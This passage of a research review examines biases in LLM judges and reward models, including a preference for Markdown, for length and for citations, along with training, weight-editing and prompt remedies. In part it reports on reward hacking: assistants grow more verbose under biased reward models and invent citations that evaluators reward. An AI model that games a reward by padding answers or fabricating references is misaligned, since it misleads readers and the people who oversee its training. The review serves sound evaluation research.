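Here $r_c$ is the reward of the preferred answer, $r_r$ is that of the ordinary rejected answer, and the $r_i$ are the rewards of the $n$ answers with an added cue. The parameter $\tau$, which JudgeBiasBench sets to 0.5, controls how strongly reward differences affect the loss. With $n=0$ and $\tau=1$, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. If the preferred answer leads the ordinary rejected answer by 1 but ties with one that has the cue, the loss is 0.76. It falls to 0.24 when the preferred answer leads both by 1, so minimizing the loss trains the model to score the wrong answer with the cue below the preferred one.

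The next table compares this training with ordinary training and with training on Park and colleagues' OffsetBias data. All figures are percentages. On the last two benchmarks, a generative judge's verdict counts as correct only if it is right in both orders, so the generative judges' scores there aren't comparable with the scalar models'.

| Evaluator | Training data | Accuracy before edits | Accuracy after edits | BSR | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
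|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 |
| | With OffsetBias | 74.8 | 66.9 | 20.5 | 77.4 | 51.4 |
| | With cue examples | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 |
| Scalar, Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 60.9 |
| | With OffsetBias | 77.4 | 60.9 | 29.6 | 89.3 | 61.4 |
| | With cue examples | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 |
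| Scalar, Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary | 79.8 | 60.0 | 31.2 | 89.4 | 60.6 |
| | With OffsetBias | 78.4 | 63.5 | 27.7 | 87.3 | 60.0 |
| | With cue examples | 77.2 | 83.7 | 9.3 | 89.9 | 56.6 |

The cue examples roughly halved the generative judge's rate and cut the scalar models' rates by about two thirds. The two evaluators built on Qwen2.5 7B ended up with similar rates, 10.8% and 12.2%, although their rates had been far apart after ordinary training. The cue examples also lowered JudgeBench scores by 2.6 to 4 points.

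Most of the scalar model's improvement came from adding the cue examples. With the standard loss, which stops falling once the preferred answer leads by 1, adding them lowered the Qwen model's rate from 33.3% to 14.4%. Changing only the loss lowered it to 30.4%. For the generative judge, increasing the number of cue examples to match the number of ordinary pairs didn't lower the rate any further, and its RewardBench score fell to 75.2%.

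All three models trained on the cue examples were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate after the edits than before. An evaluator that ignored the cues should have about the same accuracy both times. The filter may explain some of the rise, because it kept only edited pairs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had judged correctly. But the models may also have learned to treat a cue as a sign of the worse answer, since the cue was always on the worse answer in the cue examples. Testing them with the cue on the better answer would show whether they had overcorrected.

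The training also covered the same types of bias as the test, so the gains may not carry over to other types. Yin and colleagues tried an existing 8-billion-parameter bias detector trained on four types of bias. When judges used its feedback on three other types, their accuracy fell in five of nine cases.

### Testing other repairs on the benchmark

*RewardExplainer* trains a small language model to read two answers and suggest features that might explain why a reward model scored one higher, without starting from a list of biases. To check a suggestion, another model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passes if these edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one. DPO then trains the small model to prefer suggestions that pass.

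To find likely biases, the researchers looked at pairs on which a reward model disagreed with people and kept the features that had passed both checks. This produced six features for RM-Mistral 7B, including padding, prestigious-sounding language, unnecessary restatement of the user's situation and spurious precision. In an example of spurious precision, the plain response says "You can expect around 70% accuracy", and the biased version adds that this forecast is made with "roughly 80–90% confidence".

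The researchers fine-tuned three reward models on an equal mix of ordinary preference pairs and examples that opposed these features. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on an equal amount of ordinary data alone. The table gives accuracy on JudgeBiasBench in per cent.

| Reward model | Original | Control | Targeted repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
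| Skywork-Reward-V2 1.7B | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

The repair beat the control by 5.3 points for FsfairX and 4.4 for RM-Mistral, so extra training alone doesn't explain those gains. For the newer Skywork model, the difference was only 0.3 points. The paper doesn't report bias sensitivity rates, so it's unclear how much of the improvement reflects better judgment of content.

It is also possible to repair a scalar model without retraining it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, changed only the final linear layer, which turns the internal representation $h$ into a reward through a list of weights $w$. For each attribute, such as length or confidence, they estimated the direction $c$ in which the representation tends to move when the attribute increases. They then subtracted some of the weight along that direction:

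$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top c}{c^\top c}\,c.$$

With $\lambda=1$, movement along $c$ no longer affects the reward. The researchers chose $\lambda$ separately for each attribute, limiting the loss of accuracy on ordinary preference pairs. For a new dataset, the method uses the answers and their scores to select which edits to apply. It doesn't need labels showing which answers are better.

Average accuracy on JudgeBiasBench across five scalar models rose from 67.0% to 73.9%. RM-Mistral gained the most, going from 63.2% to 76.6%, while the same small Skywork-Reward-V2 model gained only 1.7 points. RM-Mistral's starting score differs by nearly 6 points from the one in *RewardExplainer*. The two papers evidently used the benchmark differently, so comparing their final scores can't show which repair is better.

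Editing the reward model also affected an assistant trained on its scores. Qwen3 4B's answers averaged 274 words before GRPO training. They grew to 331 words with the original RM-Mistral as the reward model, but only to 285 with the edited one. Claude Sonnet 5, as the judge, rated the answers from the assistant trained with the edited model slightly higher for quality, at 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29.

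## Markdown against plain prose: what instructions to an LLM judge can change

In *Judging the Judges*, Sadman Kabir Soumik tested whether changing an LLM judge's prompt or calling the judge more than once reduces its preference for Markdown over plain prose. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference by 21% in one judge and 28% in another. The method that most increased agreement with people barely changed the preference for Markdown.

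### Fifty answers in two formats

The test uses 50 questions, ten each on mathematics, coding, factual knowledge, instruction following and creative writing. For each question, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, so the expected verdict is a tie. Soumik showed each pair in both orders, for 100 verdicts per judge, and calculated a signed score:

$$b = P(\text{Markdown preferred}) - P(\text{prose preferred}).$$

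The score $b$ runs from −1 to 1, and ties count as 0. The cue win rate is $(1+b)/2$, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of +0.76 means a rate of 88%. In 100 comparisons, it could have chosen Markdown 88 times and prose 12 times, or Markdown 80 times and prose 4 times, with 16 ties.

| Judge | Score | Cue win rate | Mathematics | Coding | Factual | Instructions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
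| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | 88% | +1.00 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | 86% | +0.95 | +0.85 | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | 84% | +1.00 | +0.90 | +1.00 | +0.50 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | 70% | +0.25 | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.55 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | 55% | +0.35 | −0.15 | +0.40 | +0.35 | −0.45 |

All five judges favored Markdown less in creative writing than in any other topic, though each topic score rests on only 20 verdicts. Human readers may too, since headings and lists suit a worked calculation better than a story. GPT-4o looks nearly neutral overall because its preference for prose in creative writing and coding offsets much of its preference for Markdown in the other three topics.

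Soumik originally always put the Markdown answer first, then added the reverse order in a revision. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) quotes scores of 0.76 to 0.92, apparently from the earlier version. Some of the original preference for Markdown may have been a preference for the first answer. The judges showed almost no position bias when both answers were identical, but a judge can easily call a tie in that case.

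### Comparing the judges with two readers

To check whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs and chose the version they would rather read and use. They chose Markdown in 57% of their 60 verdicts. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%.

Llama's preference for Markdown was stronger than the 73% suggests, because it chose prose in only 3% of the pairs and called the rest ties. Its cue win rate was therefore 85%, compared with 70% over all 50 pairs. The rate may be higher because the 30 pairs included more of the questions on which Llama favours Markdown, or because the comparison used only the order with Markdown first.

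The human baseline is much less certain than the judges' figures. One reader chose Markdown 63% of the time and the other 50%, and they agreed on 53% of the pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Soumik gives a margin of error of ±13 points, but two people are too few to show how much readers' tastes vary, and one of them had designed the experiment. Soumik excluded the votes of a third person, who picked the first answer in all 30 pairs. The readers also saw rendered headings and bold text, while the judges read the raw symbols. If rendering makes Markdown more appealing, people reading the raw symbols would have chosen it even less often.

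Soumik's paper gives conflicting accounts of length bias. According to its list of main claims, all the judges preferred concise answers. But in the detailed results, Llama (+0.44), Gemini 2.5 Pro (+0.40) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (+0.24) preferred answers with added filler, while GPT-4o (−0.04) was neutral and Claude (−0.12) slightly preferred the shorter version. The detailed results are probably right, because Soumik explains that an earlier calculation had confused the longer answer with the one shown first. They also contradict the claim that style bias is larger than length bias in every judge, since Llama's score for length is slightly higher than its score for Markdown.

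### Order swaps, rubrics and step-by-step reasoning

The baseline prompt asks for a verdict with some reasoning. Soumik compared it with four main alternatives:

- The *order swap* calls the judge twice with the answers reversed, and records a tie if the verdicts conflict.
- The *rubric* has the judge score both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before it gives a separate verdict.
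- *Step-by-step reasoning* requires an explicit analysis before the verdict.
- The *combined prompt* asks for both the rubric scores and the analysis, and runs in both orders.

None of these tells the judge to ignore formatting. The rubric may even give it a reason to reward Markdown, since headings and lists can make an answer clearer.

The next table shows the Markdown scores alongside agreement with human votes on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of conversations with answers from different models.

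| Judge | Markdown score, baseline | Step by step | Combined | Agreement, baseline | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | – | 0.35 | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |

The combined prompt raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points, while its preference for Markdown grew slightly. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for Markdown but left its agreement with people almost unchanged. Agreement with people therefore doesn't reliably show whether a remedy has reduced style bias, because better judgment of content also raises agreement.

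The number of ties a judge calls also affects its agreement with people. People called 97 of the 400 comparisons ties, and a judge's verdict counts as correct only if it matches theirs exactly. Gemini 2.5 Flash called only 17 ties with the baseline prompt, so its agreement could not have exceeded 80%. With the combined prompt it called 65, which raised that limit to 92%, so the extra ties may explain some of its improvement from 63.5% to 71.0%. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is always clearly better, the order swap lowered agreement for all five judges, by as much as 11 points for GPT-4o.

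Order swapping changed the Markdown scores by at most 0.06, which is to be expected. If a judge prefers Markdown in both orders, its verdicts are consistent, so swapping doesn't remove the preference. If it picks Markdown in one order and prose in the other, the two verdicts already cancel in a score averaged over both orders, so replacing them with a tie changes nothing. Swapping can affect the score only when one of the two verdicts is a tie.

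Soumik reports the rubric's effect on Markdown only in a chart of averages over four judges. The rubric's effect on agreement was small, ranging from a loss of 1 point for GPT-4o to a gain of 2.2 points for Llama.

Step-by-step reasoning had the clearest effect on style. Claude's fall from 0.68 to 0.49 equals about 10 of its 100 verdicts switching from Markdown to prose, or 19 switching to a tie. With only 50 questions, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. The cue win rate was still about 75% for Claude and 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which suggests that reasoning removes only part of the preference. The reduction fits the low formatting rates of some reasoning judges on JudgeBiasBench.

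### Warning the judge, or asking it to review its verdict

Soumik recommends telling judges to disregard formatting but did not test this. Yin and colleagues tested it on 500 pairs of mathematical solutions in which the wrong solution looks more professional. In one pair, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas. The correct solution is in plain text and gives a total of 490 fruits. The wrong one gives 290 and has three step headings, typeset equations and a box around the answer.

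The standard prompt already included instructions to focus on correctness and avoid bias. The warning contained a description of formatting bias, the sentence "A beautifully formatted wrong answer is still wrong," and an instruction not to penalise plain or messy solutions.

In *self-debiasing*, the judge gives a verdict under the standard prompt, writes a step-by-step analysis of whether formatting influenced that verdict, then reads the analysis and decides again. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the correct solution.

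| Judge | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 98.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2 | 94.6 | 97.2 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 91.2 | 90.8 | 95.6 |

With the warning, each judge gave two to four fewer correct verdicts out of 500, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude and gpt-oss had few errors to correct, but Gemma had 44 and the warning didn't help it either. Self-debiasing cut Gemma's errors to 22.

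The judge may have improved by rechecking the mathematics rather than by resisting the formatting. Writing out an analysis of the two solutions gives it another chance to notice a wrong calculation, whereas the standard prompt forbids any explanation. A useful control would ask the judge to check its verdict again without mentioning bias. In the paper's closest test, the prompt asked Claude to look for any systematic bias, without naming formatting. Its accuracy was 97.4%, about the same as with the standard prompt, but Claude had already made so few errors that the result is weak evidence about Gemma.

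Yin and colleagues suggest that judges have knowledge of such biases but don't apply it by default. That would explain why warnings helped so much with invented citations, raising Gemma's accuracy from 51.0% to 74.8%, but not why the warning about formatting had no benefit. A judge can discount a citation when told to, but it still has to find the mistake in the mathematics to reject a polished solution.

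### Judges released in 2026

In July 2026, Ballı added a single bullet mark to the front of factual answers and asked three newer judges which version was more faithful to the source. GLM-5.2 chose the bulleted version about 90% of the time for answers of one or two words and 65% for answers of 16 words or more. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose it more often for longer answers, rising from 24% for short English answers and 43% for short Turkish ones to 81% for long ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose the bulleted version.

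The order was fixed and the judges had to answer A or B, so these figures mix a preference for the bullet with a preference for one position. A judge that picked the same position whenever the content was identical would get the same 0% to 2% as Gemini. The long answers were also all in Turkish and came from a different model than the short Turkish ones, so length may not have caused the shifts.

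Ballı is more persuasive about how such experiments go wrong. A shared setting had cut one model's generated answers to about two words. This produced a 32-point gap in one judge's accuracy between Turkish and English, which persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 to 500 items. The gap disappeared only after Ballı read the answers and found the fault. Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 generated items from each condition before calculating anything. The same precaution applies to pairs in Markdown and prose.

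In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested more recent judges in October, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. None of their 12 tests involves Markdown, but they show how judges behave when told to ignore a cue, because every prompt told the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names.

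Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original prompt twice, so they could subtract the verdicts that change by chance. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 in 100 verdicts beyond chance for the five judges from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, two older judges given the same instruction. Newer judges may follow the instruction better or may no longer need it. Running the test without the instruction would have shown which.

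Even with the instruction about length, all five new judges too often switched their verdicts away from the better answer when the researchers padded it. Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, but both answers in these pairs were correct and complete, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. Padding can remove that advantage, and when it does, the judges are right to change their verdicts.

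### Finding cues that no one has listed

A warning or a rubric can address only the cues its writer has thought of. HUB-J, the method in *Auditing the Judge*, finds cues by looking at cases where LLM judges and people disagree. It then measures each cue's strength on cases where they agree, by rewriting answers to include the cue and recording how often the judge changes its verdict. Human votes therefore determine which cues count as biases, so the method would have no grounds to flag lists if people and judges liked them equally.

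EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that researchers from Microsoft and Yonsei University found the cues in 1,830 cases of unanimous disagreement from five public datasets. Rewriting an answer as a comprehensive list reversed the most verdicts, 28.6% on average across judges. The rates were 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for a narrative structure.

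GPT-4o reversed 39.4% of its verdicts after the list rewrites, although it showed hardly any overall preference for Markdown in Soumik's test. This may be because a *comprehensive* list covers more points than the original answer. Length could also account for much of the effect, since changing the length of answers reversed 36.6% of GPT-4o's verdicts in a separate test. Chance probably explains little, because GPT-4o changed fewer than 5% of its verdicts in each of Lukassen and colleagues' two datasets when they repeated the prompts. But people might also have changed their minds if a rewrite made an answer more complete, and only new human votes on the rewritten answers could show how many of the reversals were mistakes.

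Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BiasScope*, automated the search for biases without using human votes. They began with seven known biases and had a large Qwen model rewrite wrong answers to include one of them. A smaller judge then compared the answers and explained its choices. When it chose wrongly, the researchers asked it to elaborate on its reasoning, and the large model used these explanations to propose new biases. They tested each proposed bias by adding it to wrong answers from JudgeBench, and kept it if the judge then made more errors. They repeated the process up to four times.

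The search found 14 to 48 biases in each of seven judges. They include preferences for novel information and for answers that repeat the source's exact words. The cues raised the judges' error rates on JudgeBench by 6.9 points on average, with the largest rise for Llama 3.1 8B, from 41.7% to 52.5%.

Lai and colleagues kept any cue that increased errors at all, so a harmless cue would pass about half the time by chance. They also measured the average effect on the same benchmark they had used to select the cues, which makes the effect look larger than it would on new data. The method is better suited to suggesting cues for a controlled test than to estimating how strong they are.

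### Correcting a verdict after the judge has given it

HUB-J also includes a correction that leaves the judge unchanged. It uses regression to estimate how much each cue shifts the judge's preference, then subtracts that amount. If a list adds an estimated 0.8 to an answer's score and the answer wins by 0.5, it loses by 0.3 after the correction. According to EconoTimes, the method corrected about 31.8% of the preference shifts caused by the cues.

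*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) compares the judge's confidence with how people actually vote in different groups of pairs. Let $f(X)$ be the judge's probability that people prefer the first answer, and let $Y$ be 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The bias for a group $g$ is

$$\text{bias}_g(f) = \max_{I}\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,Y - f(X) \;\big|\; g(X)=1,\; f(X)\in I\,\big]\Big|,$$

where $I$ is a band of confidence, such as 75% to 85%. Suppose the group contains pairs in which only the first answer uses Markdown. If the judge's probabilities in that band average 80% but people choose the Markdown answer 60% of the time, the bias is at least 20 points. The correction lowers the probability towards 60%.

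The paper's groups are position, length and model family, so it offers no direct evidence about formatting. A developer could easily add a Markdown group, because a program can detect the markup, but would also need human votes on enough pairs in that group. The paper proves that naming a group tightens the limit on the bias that remains in that group. The limit is looser for rare groups, so it would be less useful for uncommon cues such as emojis.

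In the example, the Markdown answer still wins after the correction, with a probability of 60%. This kind of calibration changes a verdict only when the corrected probability crosses 50%, so it is more useful to a developer who works with the probabilities than to one who only counts wins.

### Why scalar reward models can't follow these instructions

A scalar reward model has no separate input for instructions on how to judge. A developer could add "ignore formatting" to the user's request, but the model would score the answer as a reply to the altered request. Ordinary preference training doesn't teach it to treat that instruction as a rule for scoring.

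The other prompt-based remedies fail for similar reasons. A scalar model doesn't write an analysis before its score or a verdict that can be reviewed afterwards. It scores one answer at a time, so the order of answers can't be swapped.

Corrections that need only the evaluator's output still work. A developer can subtract the estimated effect of a cue from a reward, or calibrate the probabilities that a Bradley-Terry model assigns to pairs. A developer can also remove the Markdown from both answers before evaluation, and Soumik recommends putting answers in a common format when comparing assistants.

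However, removing Markdown has drawbacks. Deleting the symbols can run list items together, and asking an LLM to rewrite the answer can lose content, as it did in some of RM-Bench's plain versions. Stripping Markdown during training would also prevent the reward model from rewarding an assistant for putting router instructions in a numbered list or penalizing it for putting a letter of condolence in bullet points.

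## Citations and links in scientific answers

A preference for citations is harder to call a distortion than a preference for Markdown, because citations give the reader a way to check the answer, while Markdown mostly changes how it looks. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) compared how citations relate to the verdicts of people and of four language models on answers to scientific questions. Three of the models were LLM judges (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B), and the fourth, Skywork-Critic 70B, is a generative reward model.

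People tended to prefer answers that cited a wider range of sources but had fewer citations in total. Skywork-Critic penalised extra citations far more than people did, and the LLM judges favoured longer answers. When the researchers attached links to the wrong references, the models' verdicts barely changed.

### Useful and decorative links

A useful link leads to a real source that supports the claim beside it. A decorative link makes the claim look supported even though the source is irrelevant or doesn't exist. The two can look identical in the text. An evaluator without web access may recognise a famous paper from its training data, but it can't confirm that an obscure one exists.

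Suppose a useful link adds $v$ to an answer's value, a decorative one subtracts $c$, and a share $q$ of all links are useful. An evaluator that can't tell them apart can do no better than give every link the same bonus:

$$b = qv - (1-q)c.$$

If $v$ is 1 and $c$ is 3, the bonus should be +0.6 when 90% of links are useful and −0.6 when only 60% are, so whether links should raise or lower an answer's score depends on which system wrote it.

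*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested links from ten commercial systems and found that 3% to 13% of each system's links had probably never existed. It counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine web archive had no copy of it, so a few of these links may have pointed to real pages that no one archived. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research mode had the highest rate and also supplied the most links, about 113 per question.

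Models invent citations much more often when they cite from memory. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions to twelve open models, nine of which had been trained as assistants. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, these nine invented at least one citation in an estimated 74% of answers, up from 34% with a neutral prompt. A third of the questions had no correct source to cite, which raised both figures.

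A bonus for links can also change $q$. An assistant in training can invent a reference more easily than find a good one, so a bonus that suits current answers may be too high for the answers the assistant gives after training with that bonus.

Naboulsi illustrated the risk with a simple preference model that used only four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. It scored an assistant's answer above a base model's in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. The model was apparently trained on answers labelled by whether a base model or an assistant wrote them. The result therefore shows that counting citations would favour assistants that invent them, but not that real reward models count citations this way.

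People don't always distinguish supporting citations from irrelevant ones either. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), members of the public compared AI systems that search the web. An LLM then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. In a regression on the votes, supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273. Between two otherwise equal answers, a one-unit difference on the study's scale corresponds to a win rate about 7 percentage points higher for either type of citation.

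Scientists were more selective about citations in *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which ran a similar website for questions about scientific literature. Most of its analysis rests on votes from researchers who had published at least two peer-reviewed papers. The coefficient was +0.155 for supporting citations and −0.154 for irrelevant or contradictory ones. Both studies report correlations, and answers with irrelevant citations may have had other faults. Still, the contrast between the studies suggests that the human baseline preference for decorative links depends heavily on the reader.

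### How the regression separates citations from length

Hou and colleagues used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, each with a clear human winner and at least one citation in both answers. SciArena gives both models the same retrieved passages and asks for plain text without Markdown, so differences in formatting should be small. They also used 169 comparisons from ResearchQA, in which people with PhD-level training judged answers from GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

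The human voters could consult the cited sources, but the models received only the question and the two answers. The prompt listed relevance, accuracy, clarity and "appropriate use of citations" as criteria and required a single-letter reply. Each model judged every pair of answers in both orders.

Answers with many citations also tend to be long, and some come from better models. To separate these influences, the researchers fitted a mixed-effects regression:

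$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k z_k + u.$$

$P$ is the probability that the evaluator chooses answer A. Each $z_k$ is the difference between A and B in one feature, measured in standard deviations, and $\beta_k$ is the effect of that feature with the others held constant. The term $u$ adjusts for differences between groups. In the SciArena analysis, these groups include the models that wrote the answers and the types of question, so a strong model's high win rate isn't counted as an effect of its citation habits.

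The regression includes these features:

- *Citation count* is the number of citations in the answer, including repeats.
- *Citation diversity* measures how evenly the citations are spread over different sources. It is the entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the share of citations that go to source $i$.
- *Citation age*, used only for SciArena, is based on the sources' publication years.
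- *Citation mismatch*, used only for ResearchQA, counts numbered citations with no entry in the reference list and entries that the text never cites.
- *Length* is the number of characters.
- *Unique content* estimates how much of an answer's meaning the other answer doesn't cover.

When diversity is held constant, a higher citation count mostly means that an answer cites the same sources more often. An answer that cites four sources once each has four citations and a diversity of 2. Citing each of them twice raises the count to eight but leaves the diversity at 2. Citing eight different sources once each gives a diversity of 3.

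Hou and colleagues convert each effect into a change in win rate. If one standard deviation in the difference in citation count were five citations, an effect of −3.5 points would mean that five extra citations lower an answer's win rate from 50% to 46.5%, all else equal.

### Preferences on SciArena

The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, for an increase of one standard deviation in each feature.

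| Evaluator | Diversity | Count | Age | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.8 | −3.5 | +0.7 | −1.2 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 | −0.4 | +10.1 | +11.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | +1.4 | −0.4 | +11.1 | +13.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | −0.4 | −0.5 | +9.4 | +18.0 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +9.2 |

Chance could explain all the effects of age, the effects of count for Gemma and Qwen, and the effects of length for people and Skywork-Critic.

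All four models favoured diverse citations more than people did. Part of that gap may come from noise in the human votes. When Zhao and colleagues had a second expert judge 400 of the comparisons, the two experts agreed on 82% of them. Such disagreement pulls every human effect towards zero, so the models could show a larger effect even if their preference for diverse citations were the same as people's.

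Noise can't explain why the effects differ in direction. Citing another source usually raises citation count and diversity together. If both rise by one standard deviation, their combined effect is about −2 points for people and −6 for Skywork-Critic, but between +5 and +7 for the three LLM judges. The LLM judges favor longer lists of sources, while people seem indifferent to them or slightly put off.

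Zhao and colleagues' own regression on SciArena votes found that citation count had a slightly positive effect, of about 1 point. They may have got a different sign because answers with more citations also tend to have more diverse sources and more unique content, both of which people liked. Unless a regression includes those features separately, its estimate of the effect of citation count also includes their effects.

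Llama 3.3 and Skywork-Critic are the most informative pair for comparing kinds of evaluator, because Skywork-Critic is built on Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of Llama 3.3 with the same number of parameters. The effect of length was 11 points higher for Llama than for people, while Skywork-Critic was within about a point of them. For citation count, Llama was within 2 points of people and Skywork-Critic was 9 points below them. Hou and colleagues suggest that Skywork-Critic's training as a reward model may explain why it didn't favour length. If so, the training may also have made it penalise repeated citations too heavily.

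Telling each model to ignore length changed only 1% to 3% of its verdicts. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed more, from 5% for Skywork-Critic to 16% for Gemma.

### Different results on ResearchQA

On ResearchQA, people had stronger preferences than the models:

| Evaluator | Diversity | Count | Mismatch | Length | Unique content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +11.7 | −6.5 | −10.1 | +21.4 | −0.2 |
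| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.8 | +0.7 | +0.1 | +9.1 | +1.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +8.8 | +1.5 | −2.3 | +11.2 | +2.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | +4.3 | −0.7 | +0.4 | +5.9 | +7.2 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +0.3 | −2.3 | +1.2 | +2.0 | +0.7 |

The effect of length on Gemma's judgments was about 11 points in both datasets. That was 12 points above the effect on human judgments in SciArena but 10 points below it in ResearchQA. So whether an LLM judge overvalues length can depend on which people and answers researchers use for comparison.

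The ResearchQA estimates are much less certain. The 95% interval for people's preference for diversity runs from 5 to 18 points. Every comparison is between the same two models, so if one of them writes longer answers that are better for other reasons, the regression's estimate for length may partly reflect those reasons. The regression also has no term linking an LLM judge's verdicts on the same pair shown in both orders. If it treats those verdicts as independent, the LLM judges' intervals are too narrow.

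People penalised mismatches between citations and the reference list, such as a citation numbered 7 with no entry, but none of the models clearly did. Lack of web access can't explain this, because a reader can see such errors in the text without opening any source.

### Changing years, titles and links

Correlations can't show that citations caused a verdict, so Hou and colleagues also edited ResearchQA answers. They picked one of the two answers at random and changed its reference list but not its text or numbered citations. In separate tests, they changed publication years to future years, changed them to wrong past years, shuffled the words in each title, or swapped web addresses between references.

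The first three edits, which changed only the reference list, lowered all four models' preference for the edited answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. The researchers randomly chose which answer to edit, so its win rate should start near 50%, and the largest drop would leave it near 30%. These large effects show that the list's contents affect the models' judgments.

Wrong past years did more damage than future years in every model, by 2.7 to 9.2 points, even though a future publication date is obviously impossible. The models therefore don't seem to be checking whether dates are plausible. They may have memorized some papers' real dates, or the past years may have made the sources look outdated. Replacing the real years with wrong but recent ones would help distinguish these explanations.

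The researchers also looked at answers that had won in both orders before they were edited. The model switched to the other answer in at least one order in 36% to 46% of these cases after the titles were shuffled, and in 37% to 67% after the years were replaced with wrong past years. These rates overstate the effect, because answers that had won twice could only lose, and each had two chances to do so. The fall in average preference is a better measure.

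Swapping the web addresses lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points in the 126 pairs where the edited answer had at least two references, and the drop was statistically significant only for Gemma and Skywork-Critic. A swapped link led to a different paper from the one listed. The models had no browser, so they could detect the swap only if they had memorized an address or the address contained words from the title.

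The small drop shows that where a link led hardly affected the verdict, but it doesn't show whether the models rewarded the answer for having links. Swapping the links wouldn't change the verdict of a model that ignores web addresses or of one that rewards any address. Distinguishing between the two would require a version without links, as in the six-cue test from 2024, where GPT-4 Turbo and most of the trained models preferred the version with the link. The two experiments used different evaluators, but together they suggest that a link can help an answer whether or not it leads to the right source.

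### Adding invented references

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, tested six LLM judges with fake references. In their new test suite, CALM, GPT-4 Turbo invented a book, a quotation from a famous person or a web address to support an answer. The researchers added it to the answer and checked whether the judge's verdict changed. They also repeated the original prompt unchanged, because the judges ran with some randomness. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that stayed the same.

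| Judge | No change | Invented book | Invented quotation | Invented web address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 90.6 | 62.8 | 66.0 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 85.6 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5 | 80.0 | 74.7 | 81.3 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4 | 76.5 | 75.8 | 86.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.5 | 85.6 | 85.6 | 88.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 90.4 | 78.5 | 74.5 | 80.5 |

Web addresses affected the verdicts least for all six judges. GPT-4 Turbo changed its verdict no more often when an invented address was added than when the answers stayed the same. Ye and colleagues suggest this is because web addresses are short and familiar to the models. A citation to an invented book also includes an author, a year and a page number, which may make it look more authoritative.

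The reference tests used only 150 pairs, so differences of a few points may be due to chance. The percentages also don't show the direction of the changes, and an invented source could have counted against an answer. In the researchers' case studies, however, a judge's explanation listed the fake citations as a reason for its preference.

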